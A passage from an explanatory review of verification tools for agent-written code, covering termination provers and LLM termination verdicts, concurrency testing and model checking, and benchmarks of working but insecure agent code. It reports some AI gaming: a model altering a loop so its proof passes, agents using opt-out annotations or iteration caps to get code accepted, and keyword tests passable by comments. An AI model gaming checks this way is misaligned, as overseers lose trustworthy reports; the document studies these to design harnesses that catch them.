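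The competition's scoring rewards tools that admit when they don't know. According to Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, each run gets at most 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory, and earns these points:

| Verdict | Points |
|---|---|
| "Terminates", and it does | +2 |
| "Does not terminate", correct, and a checker accepts the witness | +1 |
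| "Unknown", or a correct "does not terminate" without an accepted witness | 0 |
| "Does not terminate", but it does | −16 |
| "Terminates", but it does not | −32 |

A tool can earn the 2 points for reporting "terminates" without an accepted witness, because the competition is still testing a format for termination proofs. The high scores therefore show how often a tool is right, and only partly how often it can prove its answer.

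SV-COMP (2026) published these results for the latest round:

| Programs | Maximum | PROTON | UAutomizer | AProVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,146 in the termination category | 3,734 | 3,368 | 2,616 | 2,077 |
| Complex control flow (281) | 501 | 441 | 393 | 400 |
| Heap memory (201) | 390 | 352 | 168 | 286 |
| Linux device drivers (215, scored separately) | 257 | 37 | 201 | Not entered |

PROTON won by a wide margin overall but solved almost none of the device driver programs, most of which don't terminate. UAutomizer did well on those programs, so an agent would be better off with both tools than with either one.

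### GPT-5 and Claude on the same programs

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, from January 2026, tested five language models on 2,328 C programs from the 2025 competition, about two-thirds of which terminate. The models read the code without running it or using a prover. They had to answer "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown", and supply a witness graph if they answered "does not terminate".

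Each model gave 20 answers per program, which were scored in two ways. The first used one answer chosen at random. The second drew ten answers, ignored any "unknown" among them, and accepted a verdict only if the rest agreed. If they disagreed, the result counted as "unknown". The scores below are averages over 100 such draws, out of a maximum of 4,079.

| Model or tool | Single answer | Unanimous vote |
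|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 3,685 | |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| UAutomizer | 3,334 | |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| AProVE | 2,219 | |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

With voting, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked behind only PROTON, even though they are general-purpose models with no special training for the task. With a single answer, both also fell behind UAutomizer. Voting helps because a wrong answer loses far more points than a correct one earns, so abstaining on doubtful programs improves the score. GPT-5's ten answers disagreed on only 3% of programs, and Claude's on 8%.

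The ranking is sensitive to single errors because the competition gives its four groups of termination programs equal weight, and one group, on bit-level arithmetic, has just 34 programs. By the scoring formula, one wrong "terminates" in that group lowers the score by about 550 points, more than three times the gap between GPT-5 and PROTON. In the largest group, the same mistake lowers it by about 10. The comparison also does not account for computing resources, since the models and the provers ran on different hardware under different limits.

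The programs are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The researchers think memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, partly because renaming functions and variables made no difference and the models did worse on longer programs. The programs that GPT-5 wrongly called terminating averaged about 13,500 tokens, against 4,400 for those it classified correctly. It made almost no mistakes on simple loops but failed on 15% of one group of multi-threaded programs.

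### Verdicts without witnesses

When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program does not terminate, the checker accepted its witness, a graph meant to describe an infinite run, only 41.4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 40.7%, and the other models did worse. The checker rejected graphs mainly because they didn't describe a valid infinite run. All of GPT-5's graphs had the right structure. The researchers used only UAutomizer, while the official competition accepts a witness if any of several checkers does, so the models might have done somewhat better there.

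When an agent uses a model's verdict as feedback, an accepted witness shows that the program can hang, so the agent should fix it. About 59% of correct warnings come without an accepted witness, and the agent can't tell these from false alarms. It might ignore a real hang or rewrite a loop that was fine. A "terminates" verdict has even less evidence to support it, because the prompt didn't ask for a proof, and a mistake in this verdict does the most harm.

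Sampling a model ten times and taking a vote helps with random errors, but it can't correct a misunderstanding that appears in all ten answers. An agent runs a similar risk when it asks the model that wrote a loop to judge whether it terminates.

In the same study, the researchers also asked for something simpler than a graph, a condition on the inputs that makes the program run forever, such as "n is odd". On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the condition exactly right on 87% of attempts, compared with 80% for the graph. On 40 programs that involved products and squares, it was right on 77%. An agent can pick an input that meets the condition, say n = 7, and run the program. If the run times out as predicted, the condition and the timeout together are much better evidence that the program never stops than either one alone.

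### Newer models

*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on programs from the same competition, including 50 that terminate and 50 that don't. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised 98.5% of the terminating programs and 89% of the non-terminating ones. On programs of 101 to 400 lines, it recognised only 70% of the non-terminating ones, a figure based on about ten programs. The models answered without extended reasoning, and newer ones have come out since, so today's agents can probably do better.

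A model can also achieve a high detection rate by labeling too many programs as non-terminating. GPT-OSS 120B identified every non-terminating program, but it also mislabeled almost a quarter of the terminating ones.

One of the test programs subtracts 2 from an unsigned integer until it reaches 0, which never happens if the number is odd. This is nearly the same as the `boxes` bug. Mistral Large 3 correctly predicted that the number would wrap around, but wrongly predicted that it would eventually reach 0. Across all 14 models, a more common mistake was to infer that a program must stop after showing only that it can. In a classification by Claude Opus 4.7, this mistake accounted for about half of the non-terminating programs that the models missed.

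These balanced tests make warnings look more reliable than they would be in ordinary work, where few loops hang. If 1 loop in 100 could run forever, then out of 10,000 loops, Claude Opus 4.7 at its current rates would flag 89 of the 100 that could run forever and about 150 of the 9,900 that always stop. More than 60% of its warnings would be false, so a checker that could confirm the real ones would be very useful.

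### A model that proposes and a prover that checks

RAINFALL, a system by Li, Hu and colleagues, gives a language model a C program with four gaps to fill. The added code must declare variables for the ranking function, save its old value at the start of each iteration, compute its new value at the end, and assert that the value has fallen as required. UAutomizer then tries to prove the assertions for all inputs. If it finds a counterexample or stops without a proof, the model receives the result and tries again, up to five times.

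The loop looks much like an agent's usual cycle of testing and fixing, except that a pass covers every input. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the model, RAINFALL proved that 333 of 358 programs terminate, 302 of them on the first attempt. UAutomizer alone proved 283, and PROTON 2.1 solved 311.

PROTON 2.1 includes a small language model fine-tuned to suggest ranking functions. That model solved only 15 of the 358 programs, and PROTON could already solve all 15 without it. RAINFALL's results suggest that a capable general model given good error messages is likely to work better.

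Solved programs took an average of 57 seconds each, which is slow for a check after every edit but reasonable for a check before an agent submits its work. On a subset of 170 programs, the average cost per program was 1.5 cents with DeepSeek, 9 cents with GPT-5.5 and 29 cents with Claude Opus 4.7.

The model's output sometimes broke the rules. In one example, it changed `x = x - y` to `x = x - 1` and gave a valid proof for the altered loop. RAINFALL detects such changes by comparing the code with the original. On the 170 programs, its checks caught 3 cases of altered code, 16 of incomplete assertions or variables, and 5 of assertions that UAutomizer could not confirm. But a coding agent is supposed to change the code, so a harness would have to rerun the functional tests on whichever version the proof covers.

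All 358 programs terminate, and RAINFALL handles one loop at a time. An agent that gave RAINFALL the faulty `boxes` loop would get "unknown" after six attempts. To learn that the loop was wrong, the agent would need a second tool that looks for non-termination.

### Languages that demand a termination argument

An agent could also write in a language whose compiler or verifier insists on termination. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and there the programmer can state the ranking function next to the loop:

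```dafny
while i < n
  decreases n - i
{
  i := i + 2;
  count := count + 1;
}
```

For a loop this simple, Dafny infers the `decreases` line. If the condition were `i != n`, Dafny would reject the loop, and the error message would alert the agent to the bug even if no test used n = 7.

Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language, requires recursive functions to terminate so that its logic stays consistent. If it accepted a definition such as f(x) = f(x) + 1, subtracting f(x) from both sides would prove that 0 = 1. Lean accepts a recursive function automatically if each recursive call works on a smaller piece of the input. Otherwise, the programmer states a quantity that decreases with each call and, if Lean can't prove that it decreases, supplies the proof.

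Dafny and Lean both let the programmer opt out of termination checking. Dafny accepts `decreases *` in code that may run forever, and Lean accepts functions marked `partial`, although proofs can't then use their definitions. An agent trying to get its code accepted might use these, so a harness should search for them. A subtler trick is to add a counter that ends the loop after a thousand iterations. The loop then provably stops, but the function returns the wrong number of boxes for large `n`, so its return value still needs to be tested.

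The main drawback is that most of the code that people ask agents to change isn't written in Dafny or Lean.

### Length, memory, libraries and other languages

Most work on termination has used programs of tens or hundreds of lines. The exception is Pulse<sup>∞</sup>, which looks only for non-termination. *Non-Termination Proving* (Vanegue, Villard and colleagues, 2025) reports running it on more than 100 million lines of C, C++ and Hack and finding over 30 previously unknown problems. The tool scales because it analyses parts of a program separately and combines the results. It also examines only some of the possible behaviour, which is enough to prove that a hang is real, but finding no hang doesn't show that the code always stops.

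Data on the heap, the memory that a program requests as it runs, causes a different problem. A loop that walks along a linked list stops if the list has an end. Its natural ranking function is the number of elements left, but no variable holds that number, so the prover has to work out the shape of the list. According to *Automated Termination Proofs for C Programs with Lists (Short WST Version)* (2023), AProVE proved termination for 17 of 18 programs that use lists with a method that does this. Without it, AProVE succeeded on only two, both of which created a list and never walked along it.

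Libraries are a problem for any prover. If a loop waits for a reply from a database, the proof must assume that the reply will come, because the agent's code can't guarantee it. The competition mostly avoids this problem by using self-contained programs in which special functions represent unknown input.

The competition tests termination only for C. It checks Java programs for other properties and has no Python category. Translating Python into C is an unsafe workaround because it can change whether a program stops. The repaired `boxes` loop, for example, always stops in Python but can run forever in C. Language models can analyze programs in almost any language, but the agent may then have no way to check their conclusions.

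### Is a timeout enough?

Most developers have never used a termination prover. They set a time limit and kill any program that exceeds it. For much of what agents write, this is the right choice. If a weekly script hangs, someone loses a few minutes and then has an input that reproduces the bug. A termination proof wouldn't remove the need for a time limit, because a loop that provably stops may still run too long to be useful.

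Pulse<sup>∞</sup> found thirty-odd problems in 100 million lines of code, or about one for every three million lines, which gives this view some support. Infinite loops may be rare in established code, but Pulse<sup>∞</sup> examines only part of a program's behaviour, so it could also have missed most of them.

But a time limit only shortens a hang and doesn't prevent it. Suppose a web service calls the faulty `boxes` function with a limit of 30 seconds per request. Every customer with an odd number of items waits half a minute and then gets an error. An attacker can keep 30 worker processes constantly busy by sending just one such request per second.

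Killing the program isn't always safe. A process that dies halfway through an update can leave a file half written, and a device driver that hangs inside the operating system may stop the whole machine. Sometimes nobody has set a limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that repeat model calls and tool calls without an effective bound.

In cases like these, a termination proof is worth at least a minute of computing time and a few cents. If a prover can't handle the code, an agent can ask a model which inputs might make the loop run forever and test those inputs with a time limit.

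## Model checking of concurrent code

A time limit catches a hang only if the hang happens during the test. In a program with several threads, an input that can cause a hang may not cause it during the test, because the outcome can also depend on the interleaving, the order in which the threads' steps run. The operating system determines the interleaving, and on a lightly loaded test machine it tends to produce much the same one every time.

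### Two threads and a counter

Suppose two threads of a web server both run this Java code to count a visitor:

```java
int seen = count;
count = seen + 1;
```

The threads share `count`, but each has its own `seen`. If `count` starts at 0, it should end at 2. Each thread reads once and writes once, so threads A and B have six possible interleavings:

| Order of steps | Final count |
|---|---|
| A reads, A writes, B reads, B writes | 2 |
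| B reads, B writes, A reads, A writes | 2 |
| A reads, B reads, A writes, B writes | 1 |
| A reads, B reads, B writes, A writes | 1 |
| B reads, A reads, A writes, B writes | 1 |
| B reads, A reads, B writes, A writes | 1 |

In four of the six, both threads read 0 and both write 1, so the server loses a visitor.

A test of this code can still pass thousands of times. Starting a thread takes far longer than these two steps, so A has usually finished before B begins. A thousand clean runs on an idle laptop put an upper bound on the failure rate under those conditions, but the rate could be much higher on a busy server, where both threads are already running.

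The number of possible orders grows too quickly to try them all by hand. Two threads of 10 steps each have 184,756 interleavings, the number of ways to choose which 10 of the 20 steps belong to the first thread. A third thread of 10 steps raises the number to about 5.6 trillion.

*REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) describes a real race condition in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. The engine keeps a list of loaded code blocks and a flag that is true when the list isn't empty. It checks certain memory accesses only while the flag is true. A thread that removes the last block first notes that the list is empty and then clears the flag. If another thread adds a block between those two steps, the first thread still clears the flag, and the next invalid access goes unchecked and crashes the process. The gap between the steps is one statement long and occurs only when a thread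 removes the last block.

Even well-tested projects have bugs that their own tests could expose under a different interleaving. *Fray* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used a tool to vary the interleaving in 2,664 tests from Apache Kafka, Apache Lucene and Google Guava, three widely used Java projects whose developers run these tests regularly and expect them to pass. Of these tests, 371 (14%) failed. With each of the two best search methods, more than half of the failures depended on timers, so some may almost never occur in practice. The researchers traced the failures to 18 bugs, including one that had been in Kafka for about four years. Developers have confirmed 16 of the bugs.

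### Deadlock, livelock, starvation and fairness

The usual fix for the counter is a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. Each thread takes the lock before it reads and releases it after it writes, so only the two correct orders are possible, but locks can also cause threads to get stuck in new ways.

A deadlock can occur with only two locks. If one thread holds lock 1 and waits for lock 2 while another holds lock 2 and waits for lock 1, neither can continue.

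A programmer might try to avoid this by making each thread release its first lock and start again if the second is already taken. If both threads do this in step, they can take, release and retake their locks forever without getting any work done, which is called a livelock. Programs often add a random delay before each retry so that the threads fall out of step.

In starvation, some threads make progress while another waits forever, for example because the others always get the lock first.

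Whether a thread can starve depends on the scheduler, the part of the system that decides which thread runs next. If the scheduler could ignore a thread forever, starvation would be possible in almost any program, so proofs usually assume some kind of fairness. Under weak fairness, a thread that stays ready to take a step eventually takes one. Strong fairness extends this to a thread that is repeatedly ready, even if not continuously. A thread waiting for a busy lock is ready only when the lock is free, so it can wait forever under weak fairness but not under strong fairness. Neither kind of fairness prevents the livelock above, because both threads keep taking steps.

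A run can reach a deadlock, but one that stops at a time limit can't confirm starvation or livelock, because both violate liveness properties.

### Race detectors

The visitor counter without a lock contains a data race, because two threads access `count` without synchronisation and at least one access is a write. Go has a built-in race detector, and C++ programmers can use ThreadSanitizer. As a program runs, these tools track which steps are forced into order by locks, thread starts and similar operations. They report a race if two conflicting accesses have no forced order between them.

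This is much better than checking the final count. The detector can report the race even if A happens to finish before B begins and the count is correctly 2, because nothing forced that order. According to golang.design's *Go under the hood*, Go's detector makes programs 2 to 20 times slower and increases their memory use 5 to 10 times. That is usually acceptable for an agent's test run.

The detector still depends on the tests. Go's official documentation, *Data Race Detector*, notes that the tool can't find races in code that doesn't run. Agents can help by writing better tests, and *ConCovUp* (2026) presents an agent-based method for generating tests for concurrent code.

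A program without data races can still be wrong. Suppose an agent sees a race report for the counter and puts the read and the write under the same lock, but releases the lock between them. Every access is now locked, so the report disappears. But B can still read between A's read and A's write, and the same four orders still lose a visitor. Li and colleagues encountered this problem when they adapted a set of buggy programs for their experiments. They removed the data races as a developer would after a race report, and the intended bugs remained.

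*ParEVO* (2026) tested code written by language models. It ran 13,820 generated parallel programming tasks under ThreadSanitizer and also checked them with unit tests. ThreadSanitizer flagged about 150 possible races or runtime errors. *ParEVO* inspected 50 of these and found no real data race. If the 50 were a random sample, up to about 6% of the flagged cases could still be real races. The programs use a library whose ready-made parallel operations make races unlikely, so the result shows the value of such libraries more than the skill of the model. An agent that wrote its own thread handling might do much worse.

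Go programmers have separate tools for finding deadlocks. *Automatically Detecting and Fixing Deadlocks in Go Code with GoDDaR* (2026) compares several of them on 25 small programs taken from existing bug collections. GCatch analysed all 25 but missed 12 bugs. GOAT analysed 24, found 17 bugs and missed 7. GoDDaR could analyse only 19 programs, but it found 19 bugs in them and missed none. A clean result from any of these tools is therefore weak evidence that a program has no deadlocks, and an agent has to distinguish "no deadlock found" from "could not analyse".

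Rust's compiler rejects data races in ordinary code but can't do so in code marked `unsafe`. *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort to Verify the Rust Standard Library* (2025) reports that Kani, one of the main verification tools in that project, does not support concurrency. Ordinary Rust code can also hang. In an example from *CIR+CVN* (Zhang and Liu, 2026), a thread waits for a signal that another thread may already have sent. If it has, the signal is lost and the first thread waits forever. The compiler accepts this program, and a race detector would not flag it because it contains no data race.

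### Taking control of the scheduler

A tool can also choose the interleaving itself by running one thread at a time and deciding, at each lock operation or shared access, which thread goes next. The tool can record and replay these decisions, so an agent can reproduce a failure at will, even one that would otherwise appear once in a thousand runs. *Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs* (Musuvathi, Qadeer et al.) describes CHESS, an early tool that searches interleavings systematically in this way.

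When there are too many interleavings to try them all, the tool has to choose some, and picking the next thread by coin flip at every step works badly. Suppose a bug appears only if one thread completes 20 steps before the other takes its first. The coin would have to pick that thread 20 times in a row, which happens about once in a million runs.

*A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, by Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, describes probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT), which makes far fewer random choices. PCT gives each thread a random priority and always runs the highest-priority thread that is ready. At a few randomly chosen steps, it lowers the running thread's priority below all the initial priorities. In the 20-step example, PCT finds the bug whenever the right thread gets the higher priority, which happens in half of all runs.

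The number of priority changes depends on the depth of the bug, *d*, which is the smallest number of ordering requirements that is enough to trigger it. PCT makes *d* − 1 changes. For a program with at most *n* threads and *k* steps in total, each run finds a bug of depth *d* with probability at least

1 / (*n* · *k*^(*d*−1))

The 20-step bug has depth 1 because one step of one thread has to come before one step of the other. The lost visitor has depth 2 because A must read before B writes, and B must read before A writes. If those two lines are part of a program with 2 threads and 1,000 steps, each run has at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing the visitor. About 6,000 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a bug of depth 3, the minimum chance per run falls to 1 in 2 million, and a 95% chance of seeing the bug takes about 6 million runs.

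Burckhardt and colleagues' randomised scheduler guarantees a minimum probability of finding a concurrency bug in each run. Ordinary reruns have no such guarantee, because nobody knows how the operating system picks its interleavings. The guarantee applies only to one test input and an assumed bug depth (the number of ordering constraints needed to trigger the bug), and the test must be able to recognise the failure. It is also a worst case, and they often found bugs much faster. *Variable and Thread Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs* (2012) improves the guarantee by concentrating on a few variables, since most bugs involve only a few.

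Zhang and colleagues compared several schedulers on RaceBench, a set of 75 programs with 1,500 inserted bugs. Each scheduler had five hours per program.

| Tool | How it chooses interleavings | Bugs found, out of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| REINS | An agent suggests orders likely to fail | 769 |
| SURW | Samples evenly among orders of selected steps | 731 |
| RFF | Uses feedback from earlier runs | 645 |
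| PCT, set to depth 10 | Random priorities | 489 |
| Random walk | A random thread at each step | 439 |
| PCT, set to depth 3 | Random priorities | 413 |

Probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT) set to depth 3 did slightly worse than a simple random walk. This is consistent with PCT's formula, which gives a guaranteed chance close to zero of finding a depth-3 bug in a long program. On 52 mostly small programs with one bug each, however, the same version found 44 bugs and the random walk found 35.

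REINS, which came first on both sets, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to read the code and a record of which threads accessed which variables. The agent guesses at a bug and writes a few requirements on the order of events. A scheduler then tries to meet them and decides the rest at random. For the SpiderMonkey bug, the agent's first plan produced the intended order without a crash, because the second thread had not yet started using memory. The agent added a requirement that it do so first, and the engine crashed. The agent can be useful even when it reasons badly about threads, because REINS reports a bug only after a run has triggered it.

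On the larger programs, REINS found 38 more bugs than SURW, but its guidance used between 5.7 million and 153 million input tokens per program. REINS also doesn't look for bugs that produce a wrong result without a crash, failed assertion or hang. Even the best tool missed almost half of the inserted bugs, so five hours without a failure would be weak evidence that a program has no bugs.

Many schedulers save time by switching threads only at locks and similar operations, which is enough if the program has no data races. Fray, which works this way, found 46 of 53 known bugs in one comparison, and 6 of the 7 it missed were data races. An agent should therefore run a race detector before varying the interleaving. Replaying the failing order after a fix is a useful check, but the fix may have changed the program's steps, so the agent also needs to run a new search.

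### Exploring every state

A model checker is designed to cover all interleavings of a program's threads. An explicit-state model checker stores each complete state that the program can reach, including the values of its variables and the position of every thread. From each state, it tries the next step of every thread that can run. If a step leads to a state that has already been explored, the checker doesn't explore that state again.

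Checking each distinct state once takes much less work than checking every interleaving. If two threads of 10 steps each touch only their own variables, how far each thread has got determines the state, so there are 11 × 11 = 121 states, compared with 184,756 interleavings. But each additional 10-step thread multiplies the number of states by 11, so ten threads have about 26 billion. Shared variables with many possible values add more. This growth, called state explosion, is the main obstacle to model checking.

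With the full set of states, a checker can easily find a deadlock by looking for a state in which some thread hasn't finished and no thread can move. Livelock and starvation appear as cycles of states that the program can repeat forever. To find them, the checker must also search for cycles and determine whether a fair scheduler could keep the program in one.

Java PathFinder (JPF) is a model checker that runs Java programs on its own Java virtual machine. This lets it control every thread, but its developers have to replace parts of the standard library. JPF could not run any of the 2,664 tests from Kafka, Lucene and Guava that Li and colleagues tried.

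### CONCUR

JPF works better on small, self-contained programs. *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, March 2026) is a benchmark that uses it to grade code written by language models. The benchmark has 43 problems from the textbook *Java Concurrency in Practice* and 72 variations that Gemini wrote and the researchers checked. The researchers gave all 115 problems to 23 models. A program passed if it compiled and JPF reported no deadlock, data race, uncaught exception or other error.

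| Model | Passed at first attempt | Passed within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.8% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 82.6% |

Current models probably do better than these. The figures in the second column apply only if something can recognise the correct attempt. Without JPF, an agent would have three programs and no reliable way to choose between them.

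A failure in CONCUR isn't always a concurrency bug. Of Claude Opus 4.1's 37 failures, 5 were deadlocks, 7 were data races, 9 were exceptions and 1 was a compilation error. In the other 15, JPF crashed or ran out of resources, so it's unclear whether the programs were wrong. The published breakdown is incomplete for some other models, including GPT-5, for which it covers 22 of 26 failures.

A program that passes isn't always correct either. Across all models, 829 programs passed on the first attempt. The researchers checked 115 of them by hand and found that 106 (92%) were correct. At that rate, about 65 of the 829 would be wrong. In four of the nine faulty programs, threads received wrong values. Two ended threads improperly, two had threads that never interacted, and one had incomplete classes. JPF can't detect a wrong value unless the program contains an assertion about it.

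JPF can also miss errors in programs whose threads don't interact. In one such program, two threads were supposed to share a server's status, but each created its own copy. JPF could explore every interleaving and find nothing wrong, because the threads didn't share the status. Each model also wrote the `main` method that started its threads, so JPF examined only the situations that method set up, and covering every interleaving couldn't make up for a poor test.

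Huang and colleagues call the 92% recall in one place, but it is precision, the share of passing programs that were correct. Recall is the share of correct programs that passed, which a hand check of only the passing programs can't measure. The hand check is also weak evidence about rare interleavings, since people reading code can easily overlook the same ones that a limited search misses.

The search was also limited. JPF stopped after a set time, nine seconds in the published example, and followed each path to at most ten times the depth that the reference solution needed. The problem descriptions also fixed a small number of threads and loop iterations. The researchers argue that, for a simple counter, more threads would add no new kinds of behaviour. That seems right for a counter but not in general, because a deadlock in which each of three threads holds one lock and waits for the next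 thread's lock can't happen with two threads.

CONCUR found no starvation and suggests this may be because the programs are simple. But its check reports only threads that never run between their creation and the end of the program, so it would miss a thread that runs briefly and then waits forever for a lock. JPF did not detect livelock in this setup either. A pass is therefore reasonable evidence that a small program has no deadlocks or data races, but almost no evidence that every thread keeps making progress.

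CONCUR also did not run ordinary tests on the generated programs, so its results don't show how many of the programs that JPF rejected would have passed such tests. That comparison matters most to someone deciding whether an agent needs a checker like JPF. Fray's 14% is a related figure, but it is a percentage of tests rather than of faulty programs, and those tests were for established code written by people.

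### CIR+CVN

Zhang and Liu's approach, published in April 2026, avoids most of the difficulty of checking real code. A language model first writes a CIR, a simplified description of the program's threads, locks and signals. Every shared resource in the CIR has a unique name, so the checker doesn't have to work out whether two variables refer to the same lock. Software then translates the CIR into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. A token can represent a thread's current position or a free lock. The checker explores every state of the net.

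If the checker finds a deadlock or a lost signal, it sends the model the sequence of steps that led to it, and the model revises the CIR. The checker also tests whether the program can still achieve its goals, such as both threads finishing. Without this test, a model could eliminate lost signals by deleting every signal.

Zhang and Liu tested five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on nine small patterns. The largest had 218 states, and each analysis took at most 20 milliseconds. Five of the patterns contained a deadlock or lost signal, and the models repaired them in 24 of 25 attempts. In two of the 24, the repair had removed behavior the program needed, and only the goal check caught it. Both models fixed the problem after another round.

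The checker reports possible livelocks only as warnings. It looks for cycles in which the program can run forever without finishing, but it doesn't model how a scheduler chooses between threads, so a cycle it finds may be harmless. For example, a thread that repeatedly checks whether another has finished creates such a cycle, even though any fair scheduler would eventually let the other thread finish. If the checker finds no such cycle, the modelled program can't livelock under any scheduler.

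The one "livelock" among the nine patterns is a deadlock between two threads while a third keeps running. Because some thread can always run, the checker doesn't count it as a deadlock. The goal check doesn't catch it either, since it requires only that *some* interleaving lets the threads finish. The system therefore accepted this pattern for all five models, with a warning. An agent that checked only whether its design was accepted could then write a program in which two threads block each other forever.

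The guarantees also apply only to the CIR. The language model writes the Rust program separately from the same description, and the system checks that the program compiles but not that it matches the CIR. The program could therefore take two locks in the wrong order even if the CIR has the order right. An agent could look for such mistakes by running the finished program under a controlled scheduler, which tests the real code but covers only some of its interleavings.

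## Hidden attack tests on code that works

A program can run for years without trouble and still be easy to break into, because a security flaw may do no harm until somebody goes looking for it. Since early 2025, several research groups have measured how often agents write code that works but has such a flaw. They grade the agent's code with two hidden test suites, one that checks the requested behaviour and one that carries out an attack.

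### How the experiments work

Most of these experiments start with a vulnerability that developers found and fixed in a real project, so the researchers have both a vulnerable and a fixed version of the program. They delete the code around the flaw and ask an agent to write it again from a description of what it should do. The description doesn't mention security, because people often don't mention it when they ask for a feature.

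Before using a task, the researchers run both suites on code whose status they already know. An attack test fails if the attack succeeds.

| Code | Functional tests | Attack tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable version | Must pass | Must fail |
| Fixed version | Must pass | Must pass |
| Version with the code deleted | Must fail | Must fail |

The researchers kept only tasks in which the functional tests accept the known flaw (first row), so these experiments can't measure how often functional tests catch security flaws. The experiments measure how often an agent writes the known flaw again when the functional tests would accept it.

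The main score counts code as secure only if it also works. Otherwise a program that does nothing could get a high score.

### LSCBench

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes LSCBench, which was released in October and contains 150 vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Public vulnerability records supplied 115 of them, and security experts built the other 35, all in Java, from flaws in their own companies' code. Each vulnerability yields three tasks of different sizes, in which the agent fills in the functions that contained the flaw, rewrites the whole files, or rebuilds a larger part of the project, which averages 4,120 lines. Each of the 450 tasks has about 11 functional tests and 7 attack tests.

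The researchers had to rewrite many of their original tests, because some only searched the source code for certain words. An agent could have passed those by adding the right comment. To rule this out, they pasted the lines of each fix into the vulnerable program as comments and kept the task only if the program still failed the attack tests.

Six agents each tried every task once, with no network access and with reasoning effort at its highest setting:

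| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure at all three sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 2.0% |

Claude Fable 5 produced working code for 410 tasks, and 297 of those solutions were vulnerable. Across the six models, between 72% and 82% of working solutions were vulnerable. Kimi-K3 had the most working solutions but the fewest secure ones. Claude Fable 5 had the most secure solutions, but only two more than GPT-5.6-Sol, so the order of those two means little.

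For 198 of the tasks (44%), at least one of the six models produced a secure solution. Giving the same task to several agents could therefore help, although functional tests can't show which solution is secure.

The tasks are more dangerous than most everyday code, so the three-quarters vulnerability rate doesn't apply to everything agents write. Every task is set at a spot where a programmer once made a security mistake, and for the public vulnerabilities the researchers favoured large projects and fixes that changed a lot of code. However, the attack tests target only one known flaw per task, so a solution that counts as secure may have other flaws.

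Task size affected how often the code was secure less than how often it worked. From the smallest tasks to the largest, the share of secure solutions rose for three models, most of all for GPT-5.6-Sol (from 20.0% to 30.7%), and fell for the other three, most of all for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (from 22.7% to 16.0%), although Wu and colleagues describe it as flat or rising for every model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's drop probably comes from its trouble getting large tasks to work, because the drop disappears on the vulnerabilities where its code worked at all three sizes.

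Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to reproduce the original, including its flaw, while an agent writing a whole module can choose a safer design. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Vechev, 2026) gives some support for this. On 20 pairs of C and C++ tasks, the results with secure and insecure surrounding code differed by 35.4% on average, though the difference was only 3.4% for new web back ends. When asked to explain their choices, agents attributed them to other code in the project in 76.5% of cases. They also recognised the vulnerability they had introduced in 69.9% of cases, so ignorance can't fully explain their choices.

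### Results by weakness

The results vary much more by type of weakness than by model. These figures pool all six models:

| Weakness | What an attacker can do | Vulnerabilities | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Crash the program or read and overwrite its memory | 24 | 77.5% | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | Reach files outside the intended folder, or upload harmful ones | 24 | 89.4% | 24.3% |
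| Injection | Slip commands into text that the program passes on | 40 | 86.4% | 23.9% |
| Deserialisation | Make the program create harmful objects while it reads data | 7 | 96.8% | 19.0% |
| Access control | Act without permission | 24 | 91.7% | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | Send values the program should reject | 16 | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | Make the server fetch something it shouldn't | 7 | 89.7% | 2.4% |
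| Information exposure | Read data the program should withhold | 8 | 88.2% | 0.7% |

The last two rows cover few vulnerabilities, but the six models rarely produced code for them that was both working and secure. They did so in 1 of 144 attempts at the information exposure tasks and 3 of 126 attempts at the server-side request forgery tasks.

Agents do best when ordinary careful coding is enough to prevent the attack. A typical memory-safety fix is to check that a list isn't empty before reading its first item, which a good programmer does without thinking about attackers. A good programmer also passes arguments to a system command as a list instead of pasting them into one string, which keeps an attacker from adding commands. About 35% of attempts avoided this command injection, but only 4.9% avoided code injection, where an attacker gets the program to run supplied text as code.

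### More turns and a reminder

An agent works in turns, taking one step per turn, such as reading a file or running a command. Claude Fable 5 used the fewest turns per task and secured the most tasks. Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 used about twice as many turns and secured fewer tasks. Among one model's solutions to tasks of the same size, secure ones mostly took about as many turns as vulnerable ones. Extra turns weren't assigned at random, so these results don't rule out that more turns could help, but agents that took more turns on their own didn't produce more secure code.

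A single sentence did much more. Wu and colleagues reran four of the models with a request at the end of each task to make the code secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities:

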